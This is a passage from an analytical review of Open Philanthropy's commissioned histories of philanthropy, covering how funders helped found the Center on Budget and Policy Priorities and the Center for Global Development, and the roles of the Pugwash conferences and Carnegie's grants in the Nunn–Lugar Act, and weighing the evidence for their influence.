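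Kahn's account in *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities* draws on interviews and the foundation's archive. Robert Stein, acting for the foundation, asked Greenstein how he could best use his time outside government. Greenstein proposed an organisation modelled on the analysis office he had relied on at his agency. Stein wrote the proposal and the board approved it. Three days after leaving his post, Greenstein started a small project with two staff. When Reagan's budget director released a preview of his cuts, Greenstein went to Senator Bob Dole, a Republican he knew well, who asked for a page or two on the worst cuts by the next day. As Greenstein remembers it, Dole then got half of the food stamp cuts removed.

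Later in 1981, Reagan got large cuts to other programmes through Congress's budget process, which senators cannot filibuster. Most antipoverty groups did not know how to fight cuts there. Dick Boone, the foundation's executive director, held a series of meetings on what had gone wrong, and Greenstein attended several. Stein's report on the meetings called for a new organisation to work on budgets and poverty. Stein and Boone considered only Greenstein to lead it, and they let him decide whether to start from scratch or take the money to an existing group.

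The foundation gave $175,000 for the first year and $150,000 for the second. Boone warned that the next grant would be much smaller, and he introduced Greenstein to other foundations, eventually including Ford. By the mid-1980s the Center on Budget was spending over half a million dollars a year. Karnofsky described the foundation's money as up-front support without formal restrictions, and was struck by how small the grants were for an organisation with such a senior founder. The support was not entirely up-front, though, because Greenstein had to apply again in 1982 for the second year's money.

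That freedom let the Center on Budget act as the research staff for a coalition of groups opposing further cuts, including the League of Women Voters and the US Catholic Conference. Stein had learned from Boone that a think tank funded only by project grants cannot be entrepreneurial. But Boone did sometimes steer the work, and about a year and a half in, he offered Greenstein a small supplement to start working on taxes. Around the same time, a congressional aide asked Greenstein to testify on the taxes of the working poor, and taxes became one of the organisation's main subjects.

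### Ed Scott's $25 million

Ed Scott spent 17 years in Washington, mostly as a government official, before he co-founded a software company, BEA Systems, and became rich. In 2000 he saw a documentary about Nicaragua's debts and began to look for a way to get poor countries' debts forgiven. Soskis, in *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*, found that Scott's first idea was to fly former presidents around the world to lobby the leaders of rich countries, not to start a think tank.

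In the summer of 2001, Scott met a group of former officials and campaigners, some of whom had recently worked together on debt relief. Gene Sperling, who had been Bill Clinton's economic adviser, told him that the White House never had anyone to turn to for credible information on development, and suggested a think tank that would cover all of it. Scott later joked that the group had "conspired to figure out how they could separate Ed from his money". Tim Geithner, a former Treasury official, suggested the Institute for International Economics as a model and drew up a list of possible leaders. Scott was so little known in the field that the institute's director, Fred Bergsten, would not meet him until Geithner called.

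Two of the people Scott consulted recommended Nancy Birdsall, formerly of the World Bank, within an hour of each other. He first paid for a book on debt relief that she co-wrote, much as the Field Foundation had first tried Greenstein on a short project. In November 2001 he pledged $25 million. Bergsten's institute, which housed CGD for its first six months, received $5 million of this. Scott kept the other $20 million and paid it out quarterly, up to $5 million a year. He expected to finish in five years, but when other funders came in, he and Birdsall agreed to slow the payments, and about $3.5 million was still outstanding in December 2015.

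The pledge helped CGD long before Scott had paid all of it. Economists with secure jobs at the World Bank or a university would not move to an organisation that might run out of money in two years, and Birdsall could show them that CGD's money would last longer. She hired William Easterly from the World Bank and Steve Radelet from the Treasury. Their work attracted more money, and CGD raised $10 million from other funders in its first three years. The pledge also let Birdsall turn down grants for work that did not suit CGD. Britain's Overseas Development Institute, which depended largely on a series of separate grants, was less free to refuse them.

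Scott became chairman of the board and insisted on practical proposals as well as research, but he let Birdsall pursue projects he thought were stupid. Flexible money did not pay for all of CGD's work. When Ruth Levine, an early hire, wanted to work on global health, which was not among CGD's original topics, Birdsall told her to raise the money herself. The Gates Foundation, then new and interested mainly in global health, became a major funder.

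### Tax credits in the states

The Center on Budget is the easier of the two to judge by results, because Kahn wrote a second study about one of its claims. The federal earned income tax credit, which dates from 1975, supplements the pay of low-wage workers. It is refundable, so a worker whose credit is larger than her tax bill receives the difference in cash. States can add their own credits. The Center on Budget said that it had "created the concept" of these state credits, that no state had one before it started, and that 26 states now had one.

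Kahn (2017) interviewed ten people for *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' State Network* and found that the idea of a state credit did not originate with the Center. Wisconsin had adopted a credit in 1983 and repealed it two years later, and Rhode Island had one automatically because its tax code followed the federal one. The first draft of the Center's 1987 report on state taxes did not mention the credit, and Steve Gold, of the National Conference of State Legislatures, suggested adding it. Muehlhauser defended a narrower version of the claim, that when the Center began this work, no state had a credit in effect that it had knowingly adopted. The Wisconsin and Rhode Island credits were also not refundable.

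The evidence that the Center spread the idea is better. A federal tax reform in 1986 broadened the tax base that most states used, so they could cut their tax rates without losing revenue. Greenstein urged state legislators at their 1987 annual conference to use some of this windfall to help the poor. The Center also ran campaigns to get poor workers to file tax returns and claim the federal credit, and the local groups involved later became a base for state campaigns.

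After the critical evaluation that the Rockefeller Foundation commissioned, the Center hired Iris Lav to rethink its state work. She proposed a network of independent state groups, which the Ford, Mott and Annie E. Casey foundations paid for. It started in 1993 with 12 groups chosen from 30 candidates. Six states had credits at that point, and 15 more adopted them between 1997 and 2007. Kahn looked at several places in more detail:

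| Place | State credit | Part played by the Center and its network |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Adopted 1991, expanded from 1998 | Another nonprofit led the 1998 campaign; its leader joined the network's group in 1999 |
| Kansas | Adopted 1998 | No network group yet, but the Center advised local campaigners throughout |
| District of Columbia | Adopted after a tax commission that met in 1996 | Lav, a member of the commission, argued for the credit; the victory led to a local network group |
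| Rhode Island | Automatic at first; increased after a campaign that began in 2015 | The network's group led the campaign, with help from the Center |
| Delaware | Non-refundable since 2005 | No network group; a campaign to make the credit refundable failed |

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Kansas. Carol Smith, who lobbied for the credit there, remembered often calling the Center for answers to opponents' attacks and using quotations it had supplied from Republicans who supported the credit. In Washington, the campaign for the credit began before the local group existed, so the network cannot have caused that adoption, although Lav herself may have.

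Campaigners in both Rhode Island and Delaware produced figures on how much the federal credit brought into each legislative district. Rhode Island's campaigners also collected postcards from people who came for free tax help and delivered them to legislators. Delaware's campaigners had less help from national organisations and left it to other groups to pass on their material. Kahn thought the difference in support might have mattered, but that the states' budgets were the more likely explanation, because Delaware was looking for cuts.

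Half of the 30 states with credits had a group in the network before they adopted the credit. This is weak evidence of the groups' influence by itself, because it leaves out the states that had a group but no credit. The 1996 federal welfare reform also made politicians in both parties more eager to help people in low-paid work, and some states had budget surpluses to spend. Most of Kahn's contacts in state groups came from the Center, which chose Minnesota and Kansas as examples of its work. She partly made up for this by asking to speak to the Rhode Island group and finding the Delaware case.

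Kahn could have compared outcomes in the states of the 12 groups chosen in 1993 with outcomes in the states of the 18 that were not. This would have been better evidence of the network's effect than a count of successes, though still imperfect. The Center probably chose the more capable groups, which would exaggerate the effect, but it also helped states outside the network, which would hide some of it.

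Muehlhauser concluded that the Center was probably an important cause of some states' credits. The evidence supports that, but not an estimate of how many. The Field Foundation's contribution is even harder to judge. The foundation had spent all its money and closed in 1988, five years before the network began, so its contribution depends on whether the Center would have existed without it.

### Who started them?

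Open Philanthropy had noticed this kind of founding well before the studies. In GiveWell's *Challenges of passive funding* (2013), Karnofsky wrote that his instinct was to leave strategy to grantees, but that large funders often helped create the organisations they supported. In GiveWell's *Funder-initiated startups* (2015), he was surprised by how many important nonprofits began with a funder who never worked there full-time, since most successful companies seemed to have been created by entrepreneurs rather than investors.

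Karnofsky's list already included the Center on Budget and CGD, so the two studies, which came out a year later, could show whether he had read those examples correctly but not how common such foundings were. His other evidence included a skim of the Wikipedia pages of ten think tanks, five of which seemed to have had a funder in a major founding role. He counted any think tank with a philanthropist among its co-founders, a loose definition. A reader who had worked at a foundation commented that the list of disappointments was at least as long as the list of successes. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true, and that he had not meant that such organisations usually succeed.

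He offered several explanations for the difference from business. A company can support itself with revenue from customers, but a nonprofit depends on funders from the start, and funders' interests vary widely. People with ideas may therefore wait until they know a funder is interested. GiveWell had met a professor who had long wanted to propose a new organisation to improve research but had never written the proposal because he could not think of a likely funder. If he had founded it after GiveWell showed interest, it might have looked like GiveWell's creation, although the idea was his.

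Of the two think tanks, the Center on Budget is closer to being a funder's creation, because Kramer made the first approach and Boone's meetings identified the gap. Demos' *Remembering Richard Boone* credits Boone with both having the idea and recruiting Greenstein. But Greenstein had described the model to Stein months before those meetings, and his short project had shown that it could work. Boone was also an unusual funder, since he had helped run the government's War on Poverty in the 1960s and then founded an advocacy group to monitor it.

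Scott had less to do with the original idea for CGD. Karnofsky called him "the driving force behind the original high-level concept", but Scott himself said the think tank was Sperling's suggestion. More accurately, a group of experts found a donor. Scott then did a good deal to shape the result. He researched the subject, chose Birdsall, and insisted that CGD be independent when Bergsten considered housing it permanently in his institute. Neither Greenstein nor Birdsall came to a funder with a finished plan.

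### Would the money have come anyway?

Even if the funder made the first move, it may not have made much difference, because an able founder might have found money elsewhere. The Overseas Development Council, an older think tank in the same field, had offered Birdsall its presidency, and Bergsten wanted her at his institute if he could raise the funds. The Gates Foundation had also begun to see a need for a development think tank. Greenstein had admirers in both parties, and within two years foundations were supporting another new group that monitored the federal budget, OMB Watch.

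The Overseas Development Council is the best evidence on the other side. It was well regarded and had three decades of experience, but it could not find the money to continue after the Ford Foundation stopped supporting it in the late 1990s, and it closed at the end of 2000. Interest in development rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which makes the case less clear. One of the council's former researchers thought it would have won back some of its funders if it had survived a few more years, but Bergsten thought it had deteriorated too far.

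Stein said that before Reagan's election nobody would fund the Center on Budget's kind of work on budgets and taxes. He had represented the Field Foundation, which gave him some reason to see its money as essential. But the historian Alice O'Connor told Kahn that the Ford Foundation was wary of looking too liberal and was going to wait until the Center had proved itself. If she is right, Ford's later grants don't show that Greenstein could have started without the Field Foundation, because Ford was funding an organisation that already had a record. Similarly, much of the later funding for CGD doesn't show that it could have started without Scott's money.

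Without the foundation money, Greenstein would probably have kept defending food programmes somewhere, and Birdsall would have kept working on development. It is less likely that either would have had an independent organisation so soon. The timing mattered a great deal for Greenstein, because a delay of a few months would have meant missing the fight over food stamps. It is harder to say how much the timing mattered for CGD, because interest in its subject was growing for several years after it opened.

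In 2015, Karnofsky advised funders to treat creating an organisation as a real option but "something of a last resort", because it takes much more work than supporting an existing one. The two studies give little reason to change that advice. After the second, he wrote that Open Philanthropy now had a full story of a philanthropist who had an outsized impact by betting on a new institution. The claim of outsized impact came from Open Philanthropy's own review, in which it guessed that CGD had produced at least ten times as much value for the global poor as it had spent. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that CGD's work was difficult to trace to clear humanitarian outcomes, and Soskis had not set out to evaluate those outcomes.

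Open Philanthropy later paid for new organisations too, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on AI policy. In his history of the conservative legal movement, Steven Teles also found that change came from new organisations. But much of what helped these two think tanks would also help an existing one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CGD, by then 15 years old, $3 million over three years to spend as it chose.

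## The Pugwash conferences and the Nunn–Lugar programme

The Pugwash conferences, like the Center for Global Development, began with money from one rich businessman. They brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to talk privately about nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's historians also studied the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Of the commissioned cases, these two are the closest to Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, because they concern a technology that could cause a worldwide disaster.

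The texts on Pugwash and Nunn–Lugar appeared over nearly eight years. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), dated July 2013, reviews what participants, foundations and scholars had written about the act. Paul Rubinson, a historian who has written a book on scientists and nuclear weapons in Cold War America, reviewed the literature on Pugwash under the Urban Institute grant. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) announced his review on 8 April 2019. Rubinson also wrote a full case study of philanthropy's role in nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction. Coefficient Giving lists it without a summary or date, but Soskis later linked to a copy on the Urban Institute's website whose address includes the date 5 February 2021. Judging by these dates, only Soskis's review existed when Open Philanthropy set out its AI strategy in 2016.

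### How Pugwash began and who paid

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. Russell organised the meeting with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb during the war. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalled that scientists had justified that work by the need to deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. But Germany had practically abandoned its project by 1942, which shows how badly scientists can misjudge what their counterparts in a hostile country are doing.

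Rotblat and his colleagues wrote to wealthy people in several countries and received mostly refusals and small sums. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton then each offered to pay for a whole conference, and each wanted to choose the place. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met in July 1957 in Pugwash, the small resort town in Nova Scotia where he had a lodge.

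Participants came as private individuals and met behind closed doors, so a scientist could try out a proposal or admit that an objection was sound without committing a government. The talks could have an effect only if participants took the ideas home to officials they advised or knew. The conferences therefore depended on inviting people whom officials would meet and believe.

*Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms* traces how the different visions of Eaton and the scientists shaped the meetings. Eaton wanted to include non-scientists and made sweeping calls for peace and disarmament, while the scientists preferred quiet statements on narrower technical subjects. He also liked publicity and wanted to speak at the conferences. His friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and the Lenin Peace Prize he received in 1960, gave anticommunists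 a reason to attack the whole group. The scientists disliked being associated with him but were slow to give up his money.

When Pugwash's organisers finally broke with Eaton, they struggled to replace him. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* quotes Rotblat's recollection that for years Pugwash "was run on a shoestring". It took years to open a central office in London. National groups had to pay for their own scientists' travel, and a shortage of travel money kept some people away, especially those from remote countries.

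The passages of Rubinson's review that Karnofsky quoted show how small the sums were. In 1963 the American group thought it needed $50,000 a year, but in most years it had about half that. In October 1965 it had $12,418 and could count on another $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, but it still faced $26,450 in expenses. The Ford Foundation then began to give substantial support, at one point about $20,000 a year, nearly as much as the group's entire income in 1964.

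### The evidence that Pugwash influenced governments

Historians associate Pugwash most closely with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against incoming missiles. Rubinson cites people closely involved in negotiating each treaty who directly credited the conferences.

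The 1972 treaty depended on the counterintuitive argument that if one country can shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival may build more to make sure that enough get through. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an investigation from about 2015, describes the same worry about later American defences. Officials in both countries had to accept this argument before they could agree to limit defences, and scientists who met regularly were well placed to spread it. That makes the claim for Pugwash plausible, though officials could also have learned the argument from their own analysts.

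Pugwash's influence in Moscow may have peaked in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons, and the review names his advisers Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov among them. His remark is weak evidence, since politicians tend to be generous when speaking to an organisation's founder. The fact that people from the conferences went on to advise him is stronger evidence, but they might have given the same advice if they had never attended. The historian Lawrence Wittner also credits the antinuclear movement as a whole, of which Pugwash was only a part.

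Soviet records offer a better test of Pugwash's influence than participants' memories, because the Soviet government kept the records for its own use and had no reason to make Pugwash look good. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, used the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry for a 1999 book that Rubinson considered the most groundbreaking work on Pugwash. Writing later for ISSF, an online forum on international security, Evangelista made the modest claim that he had learned "something of the impact" of Pugwash on Soviet policy from these archives.

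### Reasons for doubt

Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel abroad, so the Soviet government could decide who attended and punish anyone who departed too far from its official positions. Ruth Adams, who coordinated the first conference, told Spencer in *The impact of Pugwash* (1996) that the conferences had kept a spirit of international community alive in countries "where freedom to move was not easily achieved". Western participants could not easily tell whether a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion or one that officials had approved.

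The Soviet government's control over its delegates is a serious objection to the idea that Pugwash was a meeting of independent minds, but a weaker one to the claim that Pugwash influenced Soviet policy. A government that chose its delegates carefully would probably ask them afterwards what they had heard, and an American who wanted an idea to reach Moscow was better off telling a scientist with official connections than a dissident with none. But the Soviet government could also use the conferences to influence the West.

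Tracing an idea from a meeting to a treaty is harder still. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review report*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Privacy let participants speak freely, but it left historians with fewer records. Even a complete transcript would show only that somebody had proposed an idea before a government adopted it. Governments also had other reasons to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests for five years, the public was frightened of radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had just shown how close a war could come.

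Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite Jan Voorhees's distinction between the direct influence of such networks on state policy and their indirect influence. The negotiators' statements concern direct influence. Much of the influence that supporters claim for Pugwash is less direct, such as building trust between people who later became important, and no single document is likely to prove it.

Verdicts on Pugwash vary, partly because people apply different standards. Barnaby, in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, complained that after 36 large conferences it was fading away with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament "totally unfulfilled", a standard by which every organisation in the field has failed. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) mention in passing that its impact on world politics was "modest", as a reason why its reputation is remarkable. Mark Kramer, who edits a journal of Cold War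 studies, called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons deeply misguided, so in his view more influence for Pugwash would not necessarily have been good. The Nobel committee, which gave its 1995 peace prize to Pugwash and Rotblat, honoured their "efforts" to reduce the role of nuclear arms, which leaves open how much they achieved.

The evidence suggests that the Pugwash conferences contributed to arms control, but it is not enough to estimate how much later or weaker the treaties would have been without them.

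### Carnegie's nuclear grants

The Nunn–Lugar Act is easier to follow, because the decisive events took place within a few weeks and many of the people involved wrote about them, but its background is longer. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2005), the foundation's support for research on the Soviet Union after the Second World War led to the opening of Harvard's Russian Research Center in 1948. From the mid-1960s the foundation concentrated on domestic causes. David Hamburg became its president in 1982, and a year later the foundation launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War.

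Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) describes the programme's aim as reviving the study of international security and filling gaps in what Americans knew about nuclear policy and the Soviet Union. The programme paid for research, meetings between Americans and Soviets, and the American institutions that worked on these subjects. This field-building began eight years before the Nunn–Lugar law, which made the programme famous.

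The MacArthur Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supported the research alongside Carnegie. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between December 1984 and December 1989, the last for $5 million over five years. With this money, John Steinbruner at Brookings, Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford developed an approach they called cooperative security. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should help each other keep nuclear technology safe and reduce their arsenals, instead of relying only on the threat of retaliation.

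The foundations also brought researchers and politicians together. Carnegie and MacArthur paid for the Aspen Institute to run seminars where members of Congress spent a week with scholars. At Carnegie-sponsored events, Carter and Perry had often met Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican.

As the Soviet Union weakened, Carnegie asked three prominent figures, including Kennedy's former adviser McGeorge Bundy, to lead a committee on nuclear dangers. It then funded a task force on proliferation through Brookings. For the task force, Carter's team at Harvard wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991), a detailed study of what could happen to some 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart. The weapons were spread over several republics, and after the break-up Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the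 world's third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals. The study recommended that the United States pay to help secure the weapons.

### Two weeks in November 1991

Nunn was already worried. In August 1991, shortly after hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, Nunn attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, where a participant invited him to Moscow. He met Gorbachev there and came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviets keep control of their weapons. In the House, Les Aspin had proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid, and the two men combined their plans in an amendment to the defence bill. The White House gave the amendment little support, other members saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

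Between late October and mid-November, four Soviet visitors also came to Washington to ask for help storing and dismantling the weapons. One was Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, who told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to do it.

On 19 November, six days after the amendment failed, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter explained the findings of the Harvard study. The senators and their staff were working on a similar plan, and Carter stayed afterwards with three of their aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. The new proposal offered money for destroying and securing weapons, which its supporters could present as spending on American security.

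The Senate passed the Nunn–Lugar legislation by 86 votes to 8. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen senators change their minds so abruptly. Among the sources Soskis collected, a National Defense University case study dates the vote to 25 November, while Carter and Perry date it to 28 November. The earlier date is much more likely, because the 28th was Thanksgiving. The law authorised $500 million from the Pentagon's budget, and President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

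Carnegie stayed involved after the vote, and in March 1992 it subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by four senators, who took Hamburg, Carter and Perry with them. Nunn and Lugar then persuaded Bush to back more funding, and Congress extended the programme to environmental cleanup, the conversion of military industry and housing for officers who had lost their posts. Under President Clinton, Perry became secretary of defence and Carter the assistant secretary responsible for the programme.

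### What the programme dismantled

Lugar gave these totals for the period up to December 2009:

| Item | Dismantled or eliminated |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 768 |
| Sites for those missiles | 498 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 651 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Nuclear submarines | 32 |
| Chemical weapons | 960 metric tons |

The programme also removed dangerous material that thieves or foreign buyers might have obtained. In 1994, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Project Sapphire took 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20 to 30 weapons, out of Kazakhstan. In 1997 the United States bought 21 nuclear-capable fighter aircraft from Moldova, and in 1998 it removed 8.8 kilograms of enriched uranium from Georgia.

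These figures are impressive, but they don't show what would have happened without the programme. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in July 1991 that already required large cuts in long-range weapons, so Russia would presumably have destroyed some of them anyway, though perhaps more slowly and less safely. Other parts of the programme did worse. It tried to move weapons scientists into civilian work so that they would not sell their skills, but few found new careers that way.

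The larger claim is that the programme helped to prevent a nuclear disaster. It may have, but nobody can know how many bombs would have been stolen without it. Krepon rightly points out in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that in arms control the absence of an event can be as important as any treaty. But a funder could defend almost any grant this way, so the argument needs evidence that a disaster was likely.

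### What might have happened without the foundations

Nunn tried twice within a few weeks to pass similar provisions. The first attempt failed, and the second, which followed Carter's briefings, succeeded. This is close to a controlled comparison, and several of the sources Soskis read treat it as evidence that the study changed the result. The timing supports them.

But other things also changed. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan, and the new bill no longer looked like humanitarian aid. The Soviet visitors may also have had an effect. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose doctoral dissertation was one of Soskis's most useful sources, thought they had done more than anybody else to convey a sense of crisis to the senators, and Lugar later emphasised warnings from Russian leaders. Kutchesfahani also credited the visitors with turning the debate from aid to national security, but Soskis doubted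 this because American researchers had been making the same argument.

Mikhailov spoke to senators around 24 October, almost three weeks before Nunn and Aspin had to withdraw their amendment, so his warning was not enough by itself, at least at first. A former member of Carter's group told Kutchesfahani that Congress might have lacked the content for a law without the study, and that the researchers could never have turned their ideas into law without the senators.

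Soskis concluded that Nunn might well have got a similar bill through without the study, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast". He thought speed mattered greatly, because a delay could have left nuclear material unguarded as the Soviet Union broke up. This is persuasive for the first months of 1992 but less so for the programme's later achievements. Congress was about to go home for the year, so if the bill had failed in November, no law would have passed until 1992 at the earliest. But a law passed in the spring of 1992 could still have paid for Project Sapphire in 1994.

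It is also unclear how much of the research needed foundation money. Carter and Perry had university posts, and Soskis could not establish whether they would have done some version of the work with university support alone. He also had not confirmed how many of the study's proposals reached the final text. However, the foundations may have had influence that the usual account leaves out. Soskis treats Nunn's concern as independent of the research they funded, but an Aspen conference in Budapest led Nunn to Gorbachev, and Carnegie and MacArthur regularly funded Aspen's meetings for members of Congress. If they also funded the Budapest conference, Nunn's sense of urgency was partly a result of their grants.

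Most of the sources had reasons to favour the foundations. Carnegie's publications connect its task force directly to the law. In notes by Open Philanthropy (2014), Carl Robichaud, a Carnegie programme officer, traced the programme's origins to the non-governmental sector and foundation-funded research. Carter and Perry had received the grants, and the senators had travelled at Carnegie's expense. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum, also credits a Harvard–Stanford team with conceiving the approach, mainly with Carnegie funding. Fleishman's casebook, which Karnofsky had found too generous in general, is more careful in this case and says that tracing the act directly to the grants would be "a gross oversimplification".

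Even so, the case for the foundations is stronger here than in the Affordable Care Act study. Few people were in the room, several of them independently described Hamburg's part in bringing them together, and they began drafting the same day. Carnegie probably sped up the law and improved its content. That is a large achievement if the first months after the Soviet collapse were as dangerous as the participants believed.

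### A standing network and prepared experts

Pugwash gave governments a permanent channel, so nobody had to predict when it would be useful. But its effects were spread over decades and mixed with those of other pressures on the two sides to agree. Carnegie's grantees gave a specific proposal to particular senators in a particular week, which makes their influence easier to see but doesn't prove that it was larger than Pugwash's.

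The tasks were also different. Nunn and Lugar needed a majority in one legislature, and the United States could offer money without waiting for a Soviet concession, whereas a test ban required agreement between governments that distrusted each other. Research by Americans alone could not have done much to convince Soviet negotiators of American intentions, but repeated meetings with the same people might have.

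The Nunn–Lugar plan was new when the crisis came, though it is often remembered as one prepared in advance, an approach that some economists have made into a strategy. Carter's team had only just finished its study when he briefed the senators, and the foundations had begun their work in the 1980s to prevent war between two functioning superpowers, not to deal with the collapse of one of them. But they had a group of people ready who understood Soviet weapons, could write a detailed study in time and already knew the senators.

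The success therefore also depended on a network. The former member of Carter's group who spoke to Kutchesfahani thought that the researchers and politicians might never have connected without their earlier relationships, and others stressed the trust that Hamburg had built. Two of the Soviet visitors came from a Moscow institute that also took part in the research consortium Carnegie supported. A funder who paid only for studies, or only for meetings, would have left out something that contributed to the success.

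The long wait for results is a drawback. Between 1983 and 1991 Carnegie paid for a great deal of work that led to no other law as important as the Nunn–Lugar Act. If the Soviet Union had survived, or if a different group of experts had reached Nunn first, the same grants might now look like only a respectable contribution to scholarship. Any estimate of what the law cost philanthropy should include the full cost of these grants, which Soskis had only begun to work out.

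### Open Philanthropy's lessons

Karnofsky thought Rubinson had made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash influenced international politics while struggling to raise modest sums, mostly from philanthropists. He added that he had read a literature review, not a detailed case study, and wanted to know more. Coefficient Giving's current summary overstates the evidence when it says the meetings "likely contributed significantly" to greater cooperation and ultimately to disarmament.

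He concluded that, if the review was right, Pugwash was an impressive possible example of philanthropy reducing the risk of a catastrophe at very low cost. But he doubted that such bargains still existed in 2019, because total giving had grown enormously and he found it hard to imagine that an influential series of conferences between leading scientists would struggle to raise $500,000 a year. That figure was his rough equivalent of the $50,000 the American group had wanted in 1963; the calculator he used gave about $410,000.

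The comparison understates Pugwash's cost. The $50,000 was the budget of the American group alone and excluded spending on other countries' groups, the conferences themselves and the London office. Pugwash was also short of money for reasons other than a shortage of philanthropists. Eaton was willing to pay, but his politics made his money risky to accept, and many donors in the early 1960s would have been wary of supporting a group that anticommunists were attacking.

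Open Philanthropy's own investigation of nuclear policy gives his second lesson some support. The investigation found that large American foundations were spending about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons issues, including unofficial meetings between policy analysts and current or former officials of different countries. Foundations had come to routinely fund work similar to what Pugwash did in 1957. Open Philanthropy saw little room for more money to speed up American and Russian arms reductions, but larger gaps in work outside the United States. The room for more funding can change, however. The online discussion in which Soskis linked to Rubinson's case study was titled "Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap".

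Open Philanthropy drew no comparable lessons in public from Nunn–Lugar, though it named an office room after the act. Budiman explained in July 2024 that the act's "inception and success were largely aided" by Carnegie and MacArthur, which had funded the research on cooperative security at Brookings. This fairly describes the foundations' part in developing the approach, but it omits the Harvard study that Carter presented to the senators, Hamburg's personal role in arranging the meeting, and Soskis's view that Nunn might have passed a similar law later without the foundations.

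## The conservative legal movement and neoliberal economics

Carnegie's nuclear programme was eight years old when it contributed to the Nunn–Lugar Act. Open Philanthropy also studied two movements whose funders waited much longer for results. The conservative legal movement gave conservatives a strong position in American law schools and courts, which liberals had dominated. The neoliberal movement took free-market economics from a small group of scholars in the 1930s to the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Both movements' funders paid for field-building when their side had little prospect of winning soon.

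Open Philanthropy read existing books on both movements rather than commissioning new histories. It relied above all on *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) summarised Teles's account and drew on several histories of neoliberalism. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013) records an interview in which Teles explained his views to Karnofsky.

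### The argument for building early

Karnofsky's posts from autumn 2013 explain why such movements interested Open Philanthropy. In *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*, Karnofsky (2013) listed the main ways to turn money into political influence, including lobbying, lawsuits and election spending. He had come to think that money might have the most influence when it worked slowly and indirectly. For example, lobbyists often supply expertise and arguments to legislators who already agree with them, instead of trading donations for votes. His list also included long-term spending on networks of people with a shared outlook, such as the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative lawyers and law students.

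Three weeks later, *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2013) described a strategy that fits this idea. Nobody can predict when a chance to change a policy will come, so a funder should spend a decade or more strengthening the organisations on its side so that they are ready when it does. On this view, it matters little whether a change looks feasible today. The funder should look for important issues on which its allies are weak, because its money can add more there. It need not avoid issues with strong opponents, since groups sometimes beat rivals with far more money.

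The argument came largely from *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, an essay by Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* lists it among Karnofsky's early readings. Teles and Schmitt stressed that the effects of advocacy are often indirect. They wanted funders to make several bets that were each unlikely to succeed and to let advocates change course. In the interview, Teles suggested that a funder working on climate change might organise groups at evangelical universities to shift opinion there 15 years later, rather than buy television advertisements.

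Karnofsky thought the strategy had many merits, but he had doubts. GiveWell had not vetted the cases that people cited in its favour. Long-term plans are harder to get right than short ones, and groups that agree with a funder today may no longer do so by the time they become influential. The funder may also have chosen the wrong side of a controversial issue, in which case its success would do harm. Pew seemed to take a different approach, generally expecting tangible results within about five years. Karnofsky left open whether the larger possible effect of long-term work made up for the greater uncertainty.

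In a post earlier that November, Karnofsky had concluded that finding out how often policy philanthropy succeeds could take an "enormous, long-term effort". He had no such track record to draw on, so the argument relied heavily on a few well-known histories.

### Liberals built their network first

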